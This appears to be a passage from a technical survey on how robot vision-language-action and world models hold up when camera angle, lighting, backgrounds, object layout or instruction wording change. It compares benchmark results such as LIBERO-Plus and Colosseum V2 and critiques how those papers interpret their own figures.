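
For each of the four directions, the program turns the state and action, makes a prediction and turns the result back. It then averages the four answers. Like the voting method described earlier for rotated pictures, this evens out accuracy across the directions but quadruples the number of predictions. With the Push-T settings above, one plan would need 180,000 instead of 45,000. For a learned encoding, the designer also needs a rule for how the numbers change when the picture turns. The designer can infer one from a grid of image patches, at least for the patches' positions, but not from a single summary vector like LeWM's.

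The Push-T results provide only indirect evidence about rotation. With the anchor rotated, success rates were 20.0% for LeWM and 24.0% for PLDM, but this rotation changes only one drawing on the canvas and does not affect the pushes. The 5-degree camera rotations in OGBench-Cube are closer to a practical problem. Models with pretrained encoders maintained their performance under those rotations, while LeWM did not.

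Designers also have to check that the physics has the symmetry they build into a model. On a table seen from above, gravity acts the same way whichever direction a block slides. In a video of a falling ball, gravity pulls toward the bottom of the picture, so a predictor that treated all directions alike would have no basis for predicting that the ball will fall.

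## What happens when a robot must act under changed conditions?

Robot control differs from the other tasks in this report because each movement changes the next image, so one mistake can lead to others.

### How errors build up

Most of the systems in this section learn by imitation. Their training data pair each camera image from a demonstration with the demonstrator's next movement, so nearly all the images come from attempts that were going well. If a robot misjudges a cup's position and moves its gripper too far to the left, the next image shows an arrangement that few demonstrations contain, so the robot's next movement is more likely to be wrong too.

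A simple model shows how much this can matter. Let eₜ be the gripper's distance from the demonstrated path after t movements. Each movement multiplies the existing error by g and adds a new error b:

eₜ₊₁ = g eₜ + b.

Suppose each movement adds 1 millimetre of error (b = 1 mm). If the robot also halves its existing error with each movement (g = 0.5), the total never exceeds 2 millimetres. If it makes no correction (g = 1), the total reaches 50 millimetres after 50 movements. If the existing error grows by 10% with each movement (g = 1.1), the gripper is more than a metre off after 50 movements. A change in conditions can increase b by making positions harder to judge, or increase g by putting the robot in situations it never learned to recover from.

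New images help a robot correct occasional errors, but not an error that recurs in every image. If someone moves the camera and every object appears 3 centimetres to the left of its true position, the robot will keep reaching for the wrong place.

Lou, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Mask World Model*, argue that small errors caused by appearance build up. They compared two systems that predict future images and then work out the movements between them. One predicted ordinary colour images, and the other predicted only the regions occupied by the robot and the relevant objects. On long tasks in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, the second system succeeded 70.4% of the time, compared with 48.8% for the first. Its gains on three sets of shorter tasks were smaller, at 9 to 13 percentage points. However, it had about 42% fewer failures on the long tasks and 37% to 44% fewer on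 the shorter ones, so the larger gain on long tasks may reflect the larger number of failures there.

### From video games to simulated robots

Early tests of this kind used video games. CoinRun (2018) and its successor Procgen (2019) generated new levels automatically, so researchers could train an agent on some levels and test it on others. The Distracting Control Suite (2021) added visual distractions to simulated movement tasks. In *RL-ViGen* (2023), Yuan, Yang and colleagues extended such tests to driving, indoor navigation, walking robots, table-top tasks and a robot hand. They trained eight learning methods in fixed scenes and tested them with new appearances, lighting, camera views, scene layouts and robot bodies. No method did best in every test. One method that used an image network pretrained on ImageNet did best at indoor navigation but less well at driving in conditions such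 as a dark night. When the camera's position, direction and field of view all changed substantially, every method failed at the hand tasks except SGQN, which learns to identify the pixels that matter most for its decisions.

### LIBERO-Plus: seven kinds of change

Vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements, have since come close to perfect scores on the original LIBERO tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, October 2025) tested ten such models on altered versions of the 40 LIBERO tasks. The table gives the average loss in score for each kind of change, calculated from the paper's results, and the losses of three of the models, all in percentage points.

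| Change | Average of ten models | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera distance, position or angle | 62.1 | 37.4 | 78.5 | 78.4 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 60.1 | 59.9 | 51.6 | 87.6 |
| Image noise, such as blur or fog | 39.8 | 20.4 | 43.9 | 14.8 |
| Extra or moved objects | 29.7 | 20.0 | 23.0 | 23.8 |
| Light | 29.6 | 11.3 | 27.1 | 14.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25.3 | 15.6 | 22.1 | 33.2 |
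| Background textures | 23.1 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 15.7 |

Under unchanged conditions, the three models succeeded in 97.1%, 95.3% and 94.2% of attempts. Four of the ten models are versions of OpenVLA-OFT or build on it, so the average over all ten gives extra weight to that design.

Some of the camera changes were large, although Fei and colleagues call the changes modest. They moved the fixed camera that overlooks the scene up to twice as far away, or around the scene within a cone of up to 75 degrees. They didn't change the view from the camera on the robot's wrist, which probably explains why OpenVLA-OFT lost much less than the version without a wrist camera. But a wrist camera does not always prevent a large loss, since π0 has one too and lost 78.4 points. π0-FAST, a related model that encodes movements differently, lost only 19.1 points.

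The wrist camera also helped under new lighting. When the team replaced the overhead view with a black image, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. When both views were black, the success rate fell almost to zero.

Several models handled extra objects on the table well but did much worse when the target object had moved. Fei and colleagues infer that the models had partly memorised where to reach.

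Training on varied scenes reduces some of these weaknesses. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with new cameras, lights, backgrounds, distracting objects, wordings and image noise, and used them to further train a version of OpenVLA-OFT. On the final LIBERO-Plus test set, its success rate with changed cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. But the new camera angles in training differed from those in the test by only 5 degrees, so the higher score mostly measures performance on familiar kinds of view. The extra training did not include new starting poses for the arm, and the success rate under that change rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

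### Do the models follow their instructions?

Rewording the instructions caused one of the smallest average drops in performance, but a model that ignores instructions would also show little drop. To check for this, Fei and colleagues gave models an empty instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on a set of tasks that involve picking up different objects, but clearly worse on long tasks.

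In the next test, the scene stayed the same but the instruction named a different object, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually picked up the original object. This is a spurious correlation like those described earlier. If a scene always comes with the same instruction in training, the scene alone predicts the right movements.

Fei and colleagues' conclusion that models tend to ignore instructions completely is too strong as a general claim. In one of LIBERO's four task sets, the same scene can call for several different goals, so a model needs the instruction to choose between them. When the instructions were reworded, seven of the ten models scored lowest on this set. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate, for example, fell to 53.2%, compared with 80.5% to 99.0% on the other three sets. These seven models evidently used the instruction when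 the scene did not determine the task, but could not always understand new phrasing.

Models may also follow one part of an instruction and not another. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm to do one thing with each of two objects, such as rotating a carrot and moving a banana back. They then swapped the actions, for example by asking it to rotate the banana. Each attempt earned one point each for choosing the right object, choosing the right action and completing the task.

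π0.5, a successor to π0, scored 95.8% on the trained pairs and 38.2% on the swapped ones. It usually chose the banana correctly but moved it back instead of rotating it. The researchers' own model, w²VLA, scored 95.1% and 91.7%. It receives the object's name and the action's name separately, uses the first to locate the object and the second to choose the movement. During training, the team also hid detailed image features half of the time, so that the model could not simply infer the action from the object's appearance.

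### Later scores on LIBERO-Plus

Fei and colleagues removed tasks that all or most of their baseline models had solved, leaving 10,030. The table gives success rates on the remaining tasks for OpenVLA-OFT and four other models.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | w²VLA | LaMP | Track4Action | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 56.4% | 9.8% | 64.5% | 76.6% | 72.0% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 31.9% | 59.9% | 69.6% | 60.7% | 76.6% |
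| Image noise | 75.8% | 88.1% | 76.9% | 88.4% | 86.7% |
| Objects | 74.2% | 67.3% | 73.8% | 78.7% | 86.0% |
| Light | 88.7% | 87.0% | 95.3% | 96.3% | 96.1% |
| Wording | 79.5% | 88.6% | 88.2% | 87.1% | 86.5% |
| Background | 93.3% | 87.5% | 97.4% | 96.1% | 95.2% |
| All tasks | 69.6% | 69.7% | 79.3% | 82.3% | 84.6% |

w²VLA had the most uneven results. Its success rate was 88.6% on the original tasks and fell by only 1.6 percentage points under new lighting, but by 78.8 points under new camera positions. Tsagkas and colleagues explain that the model represents an object's location by its place in the image and learns which arm movement goes with each place, so moving the camera breaks that link. They suggest using depth measurements and the camera's known position to convert image locations into positions relative to the robot.

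The test set-up explains part of the contrast. Some simulated objects look little like what their names describe (the "cream cheese" is a plain blue box), so the team gave w²VLA the objects' outlines from the simulator. Changes in lighting cannot make those outlines wrong, whereas a model that had to find the objects itself might have lost more than 1.6 points. New wording did not affect w²VLA because a separate program converted every instruction into the same short commands.

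*Track4Action* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims to teach a VLA more about three-dimensional movement. During training, a separate tracker analyses how the scene moves in each demonstration, and the VLA learns to infer a summary of that movement from the current image, so the robot does not need the tracker when it acts. Compared with a version trained without the tracker, the VLA's success rate was 18.3 points higher under camera changes, 8.7 higher under new starting poses and 3.6 higher under new light. One would expect better information about depth and position to help more with camera changes. The comparison removed the whole added pathway, so it does not show which part of the method helped.

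π0.5 has the highest overall score in the table. Tsagkas and colleagues took its results from another study, and its small lead over Track4Action could reflect differences in training or testing. For both models, new cameras and new starting poses remained harder than new light or backgrounds.

### Colosseum V2 and its test on a real robot

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh et al., 2026) covers a wider range of tasks. It has 16 tasks for one simulated robot arm and 12 for two, including stacking cubes, hammering a nail and passing a bottle from one hand to the other. It tests 19 kinds of change: 11 visual, 4 to the instruction, 3 to the sizes or positions of objects, and 1 that combines them all. The team ran 200 attempts for each combination of task and change, which gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points for a success rate near 50%.

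They compared π0.5 with ACT, a much smaller model trained only on the benchmark's demonstrations. The visual losses in the table are averages over the eleven visual changes.

| | ACT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One arm: success without changes | 29.2% | 21.2% |
| One arm: average visual loss | 28.6 points | 7.7 points |
| Two arms: success without changes | 44.5% | 12.6% |
| Two arms: average visual loss | 29.1 points | 9.9 points |

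Morgan and colleagues report the losses as percentages, but the figures appear to be percentage points. For reworded instructions, they give π0.5's loss on two-arm tasks as 24.0% in one place and as 63.6% of the starting rate in another. The two figures are compatible if the first is in percentage points.

The average losses exclude tasks on which a model's starting success was below 10%, but the starting rates in the table include them. Subtracting ACT's average loss of 28.6 points from its starting rate of 29.2% therefore doesn't show that it almost always failed after a visual change. The low starting rates still limit how many points π0.5 could lose, as they did for DINO-WM on Push-T.

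Morgan and colleagues suggest that π0.5 handles visual changes better because of its broad pretraining and larger image encoder. They also suggest that ACT starts higher because it specialises in the benchmark's tasks, or because π0.5 needs more demonstrations. ACT's longer training may also explain its higher start. It processed about 17 times as many examples as π0.5 for one arm and 59 times as many for two, calculated as training steps multiplied by examples per step.

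ACT's success rate barely changed when its instructions were reworded, removed, or replaced with instructions for another task or random English words, so it was probably not using them. π0.5 used its instructions but depended heavily on their exact wording. On two-arm tasks, it lost 63.6% of its original success rate when the instructions were reworded and 72.2% when they were removed, so a correct but unfamiliar instruction was only slightly better than none.

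To check the simulation, the team trained another ACT model on 60 real demonstrations for each of five one-arm tasks. They tested it without changes and with six changes, including new colours, a new light colour and a different object size, using 20 attempts per pair of task and condition. Across the 35 pairs, the coefficient of determination was R² = 0.49, which means that a straight line relating simulated to real success accounts for about half of the variation. The fitted line was

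simulated success = 0.86 × real success + 15.1,

so a real success rate of 50% typically went with a simulated one of about 58%.

The simulation predicted relative losses better. After the team divided each score by the score without changes, simulation and reality differed by an average of 12.3 percentage points. Some disagreement is inevitable with 20 real attempts, because a success rate near 50% then has a margin of error of about 22 points. The check covered only ACT, and one of its six changes was a missing instruction, which hardly affects ACT. It also omitted new camera positions and a wider range of object positions, so it gives no direct evidence that the simulation predicts losses from those.

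### One visual change at a time on a real robot

The Mask World Model by Lou and colleagues learns to predict which regions the robot and relevant objects will occupy, then uses the resulting features to choose movements. It needs outlines of these regions only during training. The team compared it with π0 and with GE-ACT, which is based on ordinary video prediction. A real robot arm performed four tasks: putting food in a basket, putting a pen in a drawer, pouring water and shelving a book.

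All three models trained on 50 demonstrations per task in one visual setting. Each model then made 80 attempts under each condition, in which the tablecloth, the brightness of the light or the colour of the objects had changed.

| | Original scene | New tablecloth | New brightness | New object colour | Average retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-ACT | 23.8% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 15.0% | 0.53 |
| π0 | 38.8% | 13.8% | 17.5% | 26.3% | 0.49 |
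| Mask World Model | 67.5% | 27.5% | 56.3% | 42.5% | 0.62 |

The Mask World Model had the highest success rate in every condition. It is less clear that the model retained more of its original performance than GE-ACT did. GE-ACT succeeded only 19 times in the original scene, so its retention of 0.53 has a margin of error of roughly 0.3.

The new tablecloth had the largest effect on all three models, and the Mask World Model lost 40 points even though its training was meant to make it ignore the background. By contrast, new backgrounds in LIBERO-Plus lowered the scores of two versions of OpenVLA-OFT by less than 5 points and that of a third by 14. Broad pretraining on robot demonstrations may have helped these models, but it is not enough by itself, since π0 also had it and lost 25 points under the new tablecloth. A tablecloth fills much of a wrist camera's view, so that camera helps less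 than it does when the other camera is moved.

Wang and colleagues also changed a real scene in three ways, with a different task and only ten attempts for each change. Track4Action succeeded in 60% of attempts with a new object layout, 20% with a new towel colour and 70% with a new desk covering. The towel task was already difficult, with 40% success in the original colour, so these scores don't show which change affected performance most.

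### Is appearance or geometry harder?

For recent vision-language-action models (VLAs) in simulation, changes in geometry are usually harder than changes in appearance. In the 2025 tests by Fei and colleagues, new camera viewpoints and starting poses lowered scores by about 60 points on average, compared with 30 for lighting and 23 for backgrounds. Track4Action and π0.5 score higher but show the same pattern.

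One likely reason is that a new light or wallpaper leaves the correct movement unchanged, while a new camera position changes which movement is correct for each place in the image. An object in the middle of the image might be 20 centimetres from the gripper with the camera in one position and 5 centimetres with it in another. As with rotated pictures, a model that ignores the change will make mistakes.

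Several results do not fit the rule that changes in geometry are harder to handle than changes in appearance. OpenVLA, an older model without a wrist camera, lost almost as much to new light (72.1 points) as to new cameras (75.4). WorldVLA, which also predicts future images, lost more to new backgrounds (64.6) than to new starting poses (48.9). π0-FAST lost nearly the same amount to new cameras (19.1) as to new backgrounds (17.8). Changing an object's size also alters the geometry, but in Colosseum V2 it had little effect or helped, because some larger objects are easier to handle.

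Variety in training explains many of these exceptions. Web images contain countless colours and textures, which may help models with broad pretraining cope with new appearances, as in the recognition tests described earlier. Robot demonstrations, however, often come from a few fixed cameras. After Fei and colleagues added many camera positions to the training data, new cameras were no longer one of the hardest changes. Lou and colleagues used only one tablecloth in training, and a new one caused most attempts to fail. They did not move the camera, so it is unclear whether that would have caused even more failures.

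The ranking also depends on the size of each change, and there is no common scale for comparing a 30-degree camera movement with a new wallpaper. A benchmark with smaller camera movements and stranger lighting could produce a different ranking.

Appearance and geometry can also interact. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on 15 pairs of changes. For every pair, success was 3 to 13 points lower than it would have been if each change had removed the same share of successes with or without the other. A new background alone lowered success by about 11 points, from 97.1% to 85.8%. When the camera had already been moved, the new background lowered success by about 20 points, from 57.3% to 37.7%.
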